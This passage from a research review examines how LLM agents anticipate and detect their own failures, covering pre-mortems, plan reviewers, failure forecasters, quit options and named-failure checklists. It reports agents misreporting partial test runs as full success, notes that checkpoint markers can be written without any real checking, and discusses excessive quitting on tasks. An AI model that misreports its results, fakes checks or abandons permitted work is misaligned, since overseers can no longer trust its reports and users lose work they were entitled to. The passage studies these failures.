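Outside predictors show that the material contains information about success, but the model may not have access to that information. The predictors learn from hundreds or thousands of outcomes, while the agents in these studies received little or no feedback on their estimates. Some of the gap between predictors and agents may therefore be due to training rather than to the agents' inability to report what they know.

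Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models can use their own confidence without stating it. The design follows research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has done on earlier questions, then decides whether to answer each new question itself or delegate it to the teammate. The goal is to maximise the team's score, so the model should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

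Models could also do this by recognising questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty, then measured how strongly a model's decisions still correlated with its own earlier success on the same questions. The highest correlation was 0.3, or about 9% of the variation left after those controls. Among models whose answer probabilities were available, decisions correlated more strongly with the spread of those probabilities, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better, but few showed the ability on all four sets of questions.

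The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. It is told that this answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and has to choose a different one. To succeed, it must work out what it would have answered and avoid that. In a control version, the model is told that its answer was lost in transmission. Ackerman found that some recent models changed their answers more often than in the control version, although the effect was modest.

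These games concern single questions, so they can't show whether an agent would use its confidence during a long run. But a weak confidence signal may not be the only obstacle, because some models had a strong bias against delegating even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. A better estimate of its own chances would help such a model little until that bias was reduced.

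## Preparing for known errors before acting

The more specific form of prospective hedging requires an agent to work out what might go wrong and what it would do then. An agent that only gives itself a 60% chance of finding the bridge's designer hasn't done this.

Suppose the agent plans to search for the local engineering firm, read its catalogue and look up its partners. A limit on searches that find nothing new would be more useful than a caution that the plan may fail, because the caution applies to almost any plan and the agent could not tell from any search result when to act on it. The limit is more useful still if it specifies what to do next: "After three searches without a new document, change the query family", for instance from queries about the firm to queries about the bridge's location.

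A condition that is easy to check can still be the wrong one. This one would probably never have interrupted the railway search, because the catalogue, the obituaries and the trade directory were all new documents, even though they didn't help with the bridge. A better condition would count searches that return no new page mentioning the bridge, which a harness could do with a simple text match.

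The number three also matters because, on the figures used earlier for the stopping rule, a live lead produces three empty searches in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). After three failures, the next search still has a 6.8% chance of success and an expected value of 2.0, twice its cost. Giving up then would be premature, but switching to another line of search makes sense if it has a better chance of success, as the county archive does at 10%.

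### Imagining the failure

A pre-mortem is one way to find errors to prepare for. Before committing to a plan or forecast, the planner imagines that it has failed and asks why. Schwarz (2026), in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, reports how prominent this kind of reasoning was in forecasts by four AI agents on 1,367 questions. Another agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked ten habits of good human forecasters by their prominence in each written rationale. Looking for ways to be wrong was among the top three in 37.8% of rationales from the most accurate of the four agents, compared with 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

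The most accurate forecaster belongs to FutureSearch, the company that published the comparison. Schwarz acknowledges that nobody knows whether the pre-mortems make it more accurate. Its accuracy may come from something else, such as better research. The forecaster's rationales also include set sections for the strongest arguments on each side, so some of the difference may come from their format. Running the same agent with and without those sections would be a fairer test.

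The count also doesn't show whether a pre-mortem changed anything. On one question, the forecaster gave an 84% chance that Congress would pass a temporary funding bill and listed three ways this could fail to happen. Writing the list may have led the forecaster to lower the estimate to 84%, or the forecaster may have already settled on that number.

### A list of errors from past runs

A list of imagined errors can omit the ones an agent actually makes, so records of its earlier runs may be a better source. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-4.1 three times on each of 100 questions that require combining several facts. They kept the 32 questions on which it had both succeeded and failed. They then had Gemini 3 Pro compare the runs on each question and diagnose the errors that better planning could have prevented.

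One question was about an actor who appeared in *Sleepy Hollow* and the final six Harry Potter films. In a failed run, the agent chose Richard Griffiths, who was in *Sleepy Hollow* and some of those six films, but not all of them. In the successful runs, it identified Michael Gambon.

The comparisons produced 68 diagnoses, which a model merged into four types of error. The researchers removed one, ineffective search queries, because plans rarely go into that much detail. That left three: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, reading sources too superficially, and persisting with a tool or approach that keeps failing. The last is closest to what went wrong in the bridge search.

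When the agent writes a plan, a reviewer built on the same model examines it in a separate conversation. The reviewer receives the task, the plan, the available tools and a summary of the agent's actions so far, along with the three errors and examples of runs that failed because of them. To reject a plan, it must quote evidence of the error and explain how it would affect the task. It then rewrites the plan, using examples of runs that avoided the error as well as runs that made it.

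If the plan stops working, the agent can ask for a new one. It may state only the difficulty, not a solution, and the new plan goes through the same review. A run has at most 20 steps, and the harness forces a new plan at steps 6 and 12 if the agent hasn't made one in the preceding six steps.

In one run, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. It spent 14 steps on missing pages and irrelevant results before it asked for a new plan. It then proposed retrieving an image of the site from a web archive. The reviewer objected that the agent's tools couldn't fetch such an image and suggested reading the text of the archived page instead, which led to the answer within three steps. The objection was specific and useful, but it came late. Under the harness's schedule, the agent must have made and reviewed at least two new plans before step 15,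 yet the agent still didn't move on from the dead site.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. They compared it with two methods in which the agent reflects after acting: Reflexion, where it writes down lessons from its failures, and Self-Refine, where it criticises and revises its own output. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1.

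| Version of the agent | Tasks solved (of 165) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 76 | 46.1 |
| Reflexion | 82 | 49.7 |
| Self-Refine | 82 | 49.7 |
| PreFlect without the error list | 83 | 50.3 |
| PreFlect without re-planning | 85 | 51.5 |
| Complete PreFlect | 96 | 58.2 |

Neither the error list nor re-planning helped much without the other. This could be because re-planning gives the reviewer plans written after the agent has learned which tools and sites don't work. However, each version attempted each task only once, so differences of a few tasks could easily be due to chance. On the hardest level, the share of tasks solved doubled, but only from 5 to 10 out of 26.

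With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the complete system raised the success rate from 50.3% to 59.4%, even though the list came from GPT-4.1's runs. In a different agent framework, it raised the rate from 50.3% to 60.6%. The extra reviews added about 18% to the cost of the GPT-4.1 runs. On 100 short factual questions, PreFlect had only a small advantage over reflecting afterwards. With GPT-4.1, it answered 83 correctly, compared with 79 for Reflexion, and with Gemini, it tied with Self-Refine at 81.

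It is less clear that the reviewer recognises errors in particular plans. It flagged 74% of the plans it examined, and nobody checked how many of those would have worked. Nearly two thirds of its flags concerned a failure to check every condition in the question. Checking every condition is good advice for almost any plan, so a reviewer that always gave it might raise the success rate without recognising anything. The researchers could have tested this by removing the reviewer and putting warnings about the three errors in the agent's instructions.

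### Whose foresight it is

In PreFlect, the agent's own model reviews the plan, although another model and the researchers compiled the list. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second model to predict failures. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes an action, and a specially trained version of Qwen3.5-27B predicts whether it will lead to trouble. If the Qwen model predicts no trouble, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, it describes the likely failure and how to avoid it, and Claude chooses again, though Claude can keep its original action.

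A pilot study tested how far ahead such a forecaster should look. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, Claude succeeded at 54.6% of tasks unaided. Predicting only the result of the next action raised this to 58.5%, and predicting events up to the next subgoal raised it to 66.7%. Predicting the rest of the run gave 65.6%, but on a set of web tasks Claude did slightly worse with these predictions than with no help. About 77% of the predictions that led Claude to change its action were of a failure, compared with 29% of those it didn't act on.

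The researchers therefore trained the forecaster to stay silent unless it predicted a failure. They collected several runs of each training task and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark the steps where runs began to go wrong, comparing failed runs with successful ones where possible. They trained the forecaster on these notes, then by trial and error, rewarding it when the agent it assisted completed its task. Claude's success rate rose to 78.9% in ScienceWorld and from 72.7% to 80.4% on the web tasks.

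Much of this gain may come from knowing the environment rather than from the warnings themselves. Giving Claude the record of a similar task that had gone well raised its ScienceWorld success rate to 70.2%, compared with 71.4% for the forecaster before the trial-and-error stage. After that stage, the forecaster also outperformed other kinds of guidance that had received the same training, though the researchers made this comparison only in ScienceWorld.

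Here the forecaster largely does the recognising, and Claude only decides how to respond. In the part of the pilot where a filter passed on only warnings, Claude changed its action after 37% of them in ScienceWorld and 46% on the web tasks. It may have been right to ignore the others, since some were presumably false alarms, but the study doesn't separate these from good warnings that Claude failed to use.

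The forecaster's lessons nevertheless began with Claude's own model, which could point out the pitfalls when it read finished runs. Similarly, the coding agents gave good explanations of their mistakes after a complaint. The training uses this hindsight to produce warnings for later runs. It requires earlier runs to learn from, and the ScienceWorld tests used new variations of task types that the forecaster had already seen. Within those limits, the warnings also helped four other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

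How often the forecaster warns depends partly on its training data. When the data kept the natural proportion of uneventful steps, an early version warned at only 3.2% of steps in ScienceWorld, and Claude succeeded at 67.2% of tasks. With equal numbers of examples with and without warnings, it warned at 26.4% of steps and Claude's success rate rose to 72.3%. With twice as many examples with warnings as without, it warned at 47.0% of steps and the success rate fell to 69.9%, though a difference that small may be noise.

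### Reviewing the whole plan or predicting each step

An agent without a trained forecaster can still check its own plan, either all at once or step by step. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared these two methods on 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. Six models wrote complete plans, and a program then executed each plan and tracked the state of every object.

Some errors block the next action, such as chopping a lettuce that is still in the fridge. Others are latent, meaning the plan continues as if nothing had happened. If a robot cuts raw chicken on a board and then uses the unwashed board for salad, every action succeeds but the salad is unsafe. Latent errors are a good reason to prepare in advance. When GPT-5.4 instead received feedback from the simulator after every step, blocked actions fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The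 feedback did not show contamination, and the extra actions created more opportunities for it.

In the whole-plan review, the model wrote a draft, then received it back with a checklist. The checklist covered losing track of objects, unmet conditions for an action, food safety, appliances left on and missing steps. In the step-by-step method, the model had to predict each action's effects before adding it to the plan, look for hazards such as a contaminated board, and revise the action if it found one.

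| Average failures per plan | No check | Checklist review of the draft | Prediction before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 |

The checklist review increased the number of failures for three of the six models. For Gemini 3 Flash, failures that no later action could undo rose from 0.24 to 0.66 per plan. The share of its plans with any failure fell from 83% to 73%, so the review repaired some plans and made others much worse. Lu and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't criticise their own plans reliably. The prompt may have made this harder, because models had to return the corrected plan without any reasoning, and the plans contained dozens of actions.

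Predicting before each action reduced failures for all six models, but the most impressive reductions are hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 used low reasoning effort without prediction and high effort with it, and Claude Opus 4.6 had extended thinking only in the prediction condition. Some or all of their improvement may come from the additional reasoning. The other four models had the same settings in both conditions, so DeepSeek's drop from 6.54 to 2.89 is better evidence that prediction reduces failures.

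Lu and colleagues also tested two parts of the prediction prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Tracking the state of the kitchen reduced blocked actions from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures unchanged. Checking for hazards reduced latent failures from 1.11 to 0.55 but hardly affected blocked actions. Each instruction mainly helped with the kind of error it described. The hazard check included examples such as reusing a cutting board after raw meat, a kind of contamination the simulator tests for. It might help less with hazards the prompt doesn't mention.

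### Tasks that cannot succeed

Some plans fail because the task is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks, ten of which were impossible. In one delivery task, for example, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city. The models either wrote a complete plan or acted one step at a time, and in both cases they could declare the task unsolvable.

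The models declared a task unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts at the impossible tasks (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 came from a single task in which a robot could never pick up a ball. They wrongly declared a task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. Their declarations were therefore nearly always right, which suggests that the models were far too reluctant to make them.

Agents that acted step by step might have recognised the problem later if they had been able to continue. Any action that broke the rules ended the attempt, and about nine in ten of the missed cases ended that way. But models that wrote a complete plan could consider the whole task first, and they did no better, with 22 correct declarations in 240 attempts.

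The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are all old and have no reasoning stage. Newer models may do much better. In an earlier result cited in the study, o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, recognised 27% of impossible block-stacking problems as impossible.

The same study also tested a version in which a second call to the same model reviewed every action before the agent took it. Rule-breaking actions still ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer. The reviewer saw only what the agent had seen, and the agents rarely looked at the current state before acting. A check before each step is unlikely to help much if it relies on the same outdated information.

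### An option to quit

Having a way to stop is evidently not enough to make a model use it, but clearer instructions about when to stop may help. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 models in 144 risky situations involving, for example, payments, medical records and door locks. The user's request always left out something important. One language model both simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

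The agents received either their ordinary instructions, a statement that they could quit at any time, or a list of situations in which they had to quit. These situations included needing more information to act safely and being unable to rule out harm from any available action. Agents given the list were also told not to quit if they could first gather information safely. A researcher who didn't know the benchmark wrote the safety instructions, so they weren't tailored to its scenarios.

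In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the ordinary instructions, the agent assumes the first address is correct and sends the money. With the bare option to quit, it remarks that the choice is ambiguous but sends the money anyway, which is a failure of control rather than recognition. With the list, it stops and asks which address to use.

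On average, the bare option raised safety by 0.17 points and the list raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness hardly changed, falling by 0.03 points with the list. These averages cover very different models:

| Model | Safety, ordinary instructions | Safety, bare option | Safety, list | Helpfulness, ordinary instructions | Helpfulness, list | Runs quit with list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72 |
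| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0 |

For the six proprietary models, the list raised safety by 0.64 points and lowered helpfulness by about 0.10. The open models mostly did not follow it, and small gains in their helpfulness scores offset the proprietary models' losses in the overall average. Quitting therefore reduces helpfulness somewhat more than that average suggests, at least for models that do quit. GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness score.

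Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the bare option to a "compulsion to act". Unlike the bare option, however, the list specifies when to quit, makes quitting compulsory and draws attention to possible harm. A general instruction to be careful might have produced part of the same effect, but the experiment did not test one. The list's conditions also require judgement, unlike a count of empty searches, so the agent still has to recognise that it lacks information.

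Every scenario was risky, so the experiment doesn't measure how often these agents would abandon a harmless task. An agent that quit immediately every time would get a perfect safety score. Claude 4 Sonnet's 72% quit rate may reflect good judgement about dangerous requests, or a tendency to quit that would make it useless for ordinary work. GPT-5 came close to Claude's safety score while quitting only 12% of the time and scoring almost twice as high on helpfulness.

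## Checking a run against named failures while it is under way

Some failures can't be seen until part of the work is done. An agent fixing a bug, for example, can't misreport its test results until it has run some tests. A checkpoint during the run lets the agent examine what it has done, but the agent still needs to know what to look for. Kraishan's general instruction to check every tool result didn't help agents catch more silent faults.

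*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether naming failure patterns helps an agent during its own run. Agents received a list of named failures and, at set points, checked their own recent steps for them.

### A list drawn from the system's own runs

Each entry in the list has a name, a description and the evidence that would reveal the failure. One entry for coding agents is "Edit overbroad patch footprint", which means the agent changed files or code that the fix didn't require.

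The researchers compared a fixed list of failures, MAST, with lists that a program called AdaMAST builds from recorded runs of the system that will use them. MAST has 14 failures that Cemri and others had earlier drawn from hundreds of annotated runs of multi-agent systems.

A custom list can cover failures that depend on the task. A general list is unlikely to include, for example, a competitive-programming agent's tendency to choose a greedy algorithm when the problem needs dynamic programming. Among lists built for six kinds of task, an average of 14% of the entries in any two lists appeared in both. When the researchers grouped the entries into broad families, such as looping or running out of context, the overlap rose to 50%.

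To build a list, a language model first reads a sample of runs and notes their subject, the agents' roles and recurring signs of trouble. It then proposes failures, grouped by where a fix would go: the harness, a particular role or phase of the work, or the agent's knowledge of the subject. It then merges duplicates and removes entries that the runs don't support. The median length of 203 lists built this way was 20 entries.

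Four language models then use the draft list to label runs it was not built from. AdaMAST accepts the list if the models' average agreement on the broad area of each failure reaches a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, and otherwise revises it and repeats the test. Passing the test shows that different models apply the list consistently, which they could do even if its entries were wrong.

Cemri and colleagues therefore also built a list of failures for 117 recorded runs in which four software engineers had already labelled the errors. Models using this list agreed with the engineers better (0.68) than models using the benchmark's hand-written list (0.52). But these figures only measure agreement on the broad type of error (reasoning, planning or system). For individual failures, agreement was about 0.34. An agent using such a list could therefore recognise that its planning has gone wrong but misname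 the mistake, which matters if it uses the name to choose a repair.

### From a trace to a repair

The acting agent has the list of named failures in its context and reviews its own steps at checkpoints. Some checkpoints follow an event in the environment, such as a tool call, and others follow a change in what the agent is doing, such as moving from reading code to editing it. The last checkpoint is compulsory and comes before the agent submits its work.

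Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, can trigger a check after a tool call, when a helper agent finishes or when the task is complete. SWE-agent, a research harness, has no such triggers. There, the agent had instructions to check its work after exploring the code, after its first round of edits and before submission. At each point, it had to summarise its recent actions, its changes to the code, the latest tool output and any unresolved hypotheses. The harness rejected a submission unless the run contained three markers showing that the checks had taken place.

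Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in how a web form displays dates. It edits one file, runs the 12 tests for that file and sees them pass. It is about to report that all tests pass when the final checkpoint begins. (The example is invented, but the failure is a real entry in the Claude Code list.)

The agent's summary shows one edit, one test command and 12 passes. On the list, the agent finds "Verify partial run misreported as success", which applies when an agent runs only some of the tests and reports that everything passed. It recognises this failure in its own run because the command covered one file, while its claim covers the whole project.

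The agent then runs the remaining form tests, and two fail because the edit also changed the default date format. It narrows the edit and reruns the tests, which pass. It may attempt such a repair up to three times. If the tests still fail after the third attempt, it has to report the remaining problem instead of claiming success.

This kind of check requires much less of the agent than recognising a failure unprompted. The harness triggers the check, the list defines what to look for, and the agent only has to compare a claim with a command a few lines above it. The agent could still judge its own claim too leniently, as some models did in the tests by Khullar and colleagues.

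### Solved tasks with and without a list

Cemri and colleagues tested the checks on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 real bugs in open-source software. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, attempted each task three times under each condition. GPT-5, running in SWE-agent, attempted each task once.

| What the researchers added | Claude Code, tasks solved (of 150) | SWE-agent, tasks solved (of 50) |
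|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 (64.0%) | 25 (50%) |
| Checks with free-form reflection | not tested | 30 (60%) |
| Checks with the fixed list | 101 (67.3%) | 34 (68%) |
| Checks with the system's own list | 106 (70.7%) | 35 (70%) |

In SWE-agent, the results for the two lists differ by one task, which is no evidence that a custom list works better. The ten-task difference between the custom list and no reflection is much more convincing. Both lists also did better than free-form reflection, by four and five tasks, but with one attempt per task, a gap of that size could be luck.

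The 150 Claude Code sessions were three rounds of the same 50 tasks, so the results are less certain than that number might suggest. With the custom list, the agent solved five more tasks in the first round than it did with no added checks, four more in the second and one more in the third. The number of tasks solved in all three rounds rose only from 27 to 28, although the researchers say that the list turned occasional successes into reliable ones. That increase accounts for three of the ten additional successes, and the other seven came from tasks that the agent still solved only once or twice.

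The custom lists also had an advantage over the fixed list. The researchers built the SWE-agent list from earlier runs on Verified Mini, the benchmark used for the test. The Claude Code list came from runs without added checks on the larger benchmark that contains these tasks, and its entries reflect the two software projects in Verified Mini. One entry describes a parser that doesn't recognise a valid feature of a language, which reads more like a hint about a particular bug than a general failure pattern. A fairer test would build the list from one set of tasks and use it on another.

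With Claude Code, the comparison with no added checks also combines the effects of the list, the checkpoints and the repair loop. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the list by using the same checks and repair loop in both conditions. Of 133 difficult questions about office documents, Haiku 4.5 answered 59 correctly without a list and 69 with a custom one. It answered 20 correctly only with the list and 10 only without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10).

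Describing what tends to go wrong may be as useful as naming it. Cemri and colleagues also used their diagnoses to redesign agents between runs, and in one test they presented the same diagnoses in three forms. The redesigned agents averaged 56.7% on a set of maths problems when the diagnoses were named failures, 61.1% when they were ordinary prose and 56.7% when they were raw excerpts from the runs. These differences were within the normal variation between repetitions.

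### Which failures went away

If the list helped agents recognise the failures on it, those failures should have become rarer. For the first round with Claude Code, GPT-5 read every run and used the custom list to record the failures in it. The researchers had first removed all mentions of either list from the runs so that GPT-5 couldn't identify which condition each run came from.

| Failure recorded by the judge | No added checks | Fixed list | Custom list |
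|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a partial test run as full success | 21 | 17 | 23 |
| Changed code without updating the tests | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Changed more than the fix required | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Ignored import or syntax errors | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Skipped testing after an edit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *All failures, including rarer ones* | *51* | *36* | *48* |
| *Tasks solved (of 50)* | *30* | *34* | *35* |

The custom list named and described the most common failure, but that failure did not become rarer. Cemri and colleagues credit the custom list with reducing ignored errors and skipped tests, but the fixed list reduced both by the same amount. The fixed list also led to far fewer failures overall and one fewer solved task.

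The results for SWE-agent follow a similar pattern. Without checks, the judge most often diagnosed stray material in the patch (13 cases), followed by improvised testing (12 cases). With the custom list, stray material fell to zero cases, while improvised testing rose to 14. An agent can find a stray file by reading its own patch, but to decide whether it has tested enough, it has to judge what could still be wrong, which the list entry doesn't specify.

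These counts come from one judge and one round, and they don't record what the agents wrote at their checkpoints. An agent might have recognised a partial test run and done nothing about it, or never recognised it. Some of the failures were also harmless, as the agent solved the task in 36 of the 61 runs where the judge recorded a partial test run. Changing more than necessary was rarer but much more serious, and the agent failed the task in 11 of the 12 affected runs.

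### Telling failed runs from successful ones

The share of solved tasks doesn't show how often an agent correctly recognised a failure. A checkpoint might raise that share simply by making the agent work longer or run another test, even if the agent named the wrong problem or none.

Some other experiments by Cemri and colleagues come closer to measuring recognition. In one, a model checked 85 finished runs against a custom list of named failures. The runs covered 17 tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Unsuccessful runs had a median of four named failures, and successful runs had a median of three. Choosing the run with the fewest named failures would pick a successful one 67% of the time, compared with 58% for a random choice. The list therefore helps somewhat to tell successful runs from unsuccessful ones, but an agent that stopped for repairs at every match would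 interrupt most of its successful runs.

In another experiment, two Qwen3.5 models predicted whether finished runs had succeeded. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. On one benchmark, the smaller model scored 0.84 without any information about past failures and 0.82 with a custom failure list built from 40 runs. On a set of maths problems, the list raised its score from 0.90 to 0.92.

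The researchers then required the models to go through the list entry by entry and cite evidence before giving a verdict. On the maths problems, this lowered the score by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real flaws in the intermediate work and predicted failure, but many of these runs had reached the right answer. The models could still rank runs fairly well, so the main problem was that they predicted failure too often. Cemri and colleagues conclude that leaving the list in the context is better than enforcing a complete audit, which is in tension with their own use of compulsory checkpoints. They did not test coding agents that had the list but no checkpoints.

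Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured recognition more fully in *BenchTrace*, using 1,821 recorded runs of text adventures, simulated household tasks, web shopping and similar problems. In one run, an agent in a text adventure keeps moving between a yard and an office without making progress. Two language models annotated the failures in each run, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the important ones. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both now old, then had to detect whether something had gone wrong, locate the steps where it happened and diagnose the failure.

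Both models were right about 94% to 95% of the time on the first question, but the question was very easy. They had to judge whether the agent's performance had room for improvement, and the prompt included both its score and the maximum. Every recording also contained at least one annotated failure, so a model that always answered yes would have scored very well, and the test provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

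The other two questions were much harder. Even when the researchers supplied the correct steps, GPT-4.1 chose the right name for the failure only 56% of the time, and Qwen3-32B only 45%. Some of the names may be hard to tell apart, since the two annotating models also often disagreed about them. When answering the three questions in sequence, each model got all three right for fewer than 30% of the recordings.

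These models were given the finished run and had no other task. An agent at a checkpoint sees only the run so far and has to return to its task afterwards. But it may need to find only the latest mistake in a short stretch of work, which could be easier than searching more than a hundred steps.

### Lessons that don't prevent the next failure

An agent can also store a lesson after one run and consult it in the next. Huang and colleagues tested whether this works by showing agents a recording that contained a particular failure, sometimes followed by recordings without that kind of failure. They then placed each agent at a point just before a similar failure had occurred and measured how often it avoided the mistake.

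Methods that stored lessons usually did somewhat better than an agent with no memory. In the text adventures, Qwen3-32B avoided the failure 30.1% of the time with no memory and 43.1% with the best method. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose only from 31.3% to 32.2%.

A lesson seems to help only if the diagnosis behind it is right. For failures confined to a single step, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases when the underlying model had correctly answered all three questions about the earlier recording, and in 37.3% of other cases. The published figures also imply that agents avoided the failure only about 21% of the time when the model had found the right steps but misdiagnosed what went wrong. They did better (39.6%) when the model hadn't found the right steps. These are correlations across tasks of differing difficulty, but a lesson that locates a failure correctly and explains it wrongly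 may well be worse than no lesson.

The researchers also conclude that agents forget early lessons, but the later test situations were probably just harder. One method avoided the failure in 48.1% of cases when the test came immediately after the relevant recording, and in 16.7% when nine other recordings came in between. The plain agent had no lesson to forget, and its rate also fell by about two thirds, from 23.3% to 8.3%.

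An agent can avoid a known failure more often without doing the task better. After a lesson from a different text adventure, an agent using another method avoided the target failure 46.2% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the plain agent, but its average score was lower (17.6% of the maximum, against 23.9%). Some stored lessons were too specific, such as always going north from the police chief's office, and an agent that follows such a rule in another game can avoid one mistake by making a different one.

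In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined whether similar failures recur while an agent is still collecting lessons. Their agent worked through 500 financial reasoning tasks and failed 142 of them. For 115 of these failures (81%), a measure of text similarity found at least one later failure with a closely matching description and diagnosis. Seventeen had at least twenty later matches.

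This shows that the lessons did not eliminate the failures, but they may still have prevented some. Suppose the 142 failures were of ten kinds. All but the last failure of each kind would have a later match, so the rate would be 132 out of 142, or 93%, even if the lessons had prevented hundreds of others. To measure the benefit, the researchers would need to run the same tasks without stored lessons and count the failures of each kind.

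Nguyen and colleagues also found that a list of lessons can become harmful as it grows. On another financial benchmark, an agent that could add lessons but never remove them accumulated 919 over 1,000 tasks, totalling about 147,000 tokens. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked at 57% after 150 tasks and ended at 7%. Much of the decline came from responses with no identifiable final answer, which rose from 18% to 72% of the total. The researchers suggest that irrelevant and competing rules had made the task instructions harder to follow.

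Their remedy lets the model revise, merge and delete lessons, and shows it earlier failures that have been verified when it diagnoses a new one. Accuracy was 80.5% on the first benchmark and 59.7% on the second, compared with 70.0% and 53.6% for a method that only adds lessons. Both changes may have contributed to these gains.

### Looking for evidence against an answer

A check can also target a single known failure, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The obvious remedy is to look for evidence against the belief. Xiao and Yu tested this remedy in another part of the study in which dead-end histories kept some search agents on the wrong path.

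Agents had to answer questions such as who wrote a fictional set of mathematical tables. Three documents supported the right author and three supported a wrong one, Maren Corvane. The user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The agent could make eight calls to search for documents or open them.

The suggestion lowered accuracy for six of the nine models compared, but it affected them at different stages. GPT-5.6 Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing, and usually did not find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next often found such evidence but opened it less than half as often as it did without the suggestion. MiniMax M2.5 still opened the evidence in about two thirds of its runs, but gave the wrong author in 45% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were unaffected. Xiao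 and Yu acknowledge that the errors may reflect trust in the user as much as confirmation bias.

They then added one of two instructions to the prompt. The first was to search for evidence against the agent's leading answer before finishing. The second was to read at least one source for each answer the agent had come across. The table shows the effect of each instruction when the user had suggested the wrong answer.

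| Model | Accuracy lost through the suggestion (points) | Runs that opened contrary evidence, "search against" (change in points) | Accuracy, "search against" (change in points) | Accuracy, "read both sides" (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
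| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The first instruction led the two GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3-Next to open more contrary evidence and give more correct answers, by similar amounts.

GLM-5 became much more accurate without opening noticeably more evidence. It had already been opening contrary documents in about 74% of its runs, so the instruction must have changed something else, perhaps how it weighed them. Its accuracy rose by more than the user's suggestion had lowered it, and it had often declined to choose an answer even when the user suggested nothing, so the instruction may also have helped it reach a decision.

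MiniMax opened more contrary evidence and became less accurate. One possible reason is that the instruction to look for contrary evidence applies to whichever answer the model currently favours. If MiniMax had already read the right documents and was leaning towards the right author, searching for evidence against that answer would have taken it back to the documents for the wrong one. The instruction to read both sides could do the same. Reading more also doesn't help much if the model can't tell which source to believe. In a separate experiment, where the search tool listed a misleading document first, MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66% of the runs in which it had opened a document supporting the right one.

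A developer who measured only whether the agents performed the check would have wrongly concluded that the instruction did almost nothing for GLM-5 and helped MiniMax. The SWE-agent harness has the same weakness, because it searches the run for three markers that an agent can write without first doing anything useful. Evaluators need to measure whether the check found the right problem and whether the final result improved.

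Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and they tried the instructions only when the user was wrong. An agent that searches hard for contrary evidence might also abandon a correct suggestion, which would be equivalent to a false alarm.

### Tokens, interruptions and false alarms

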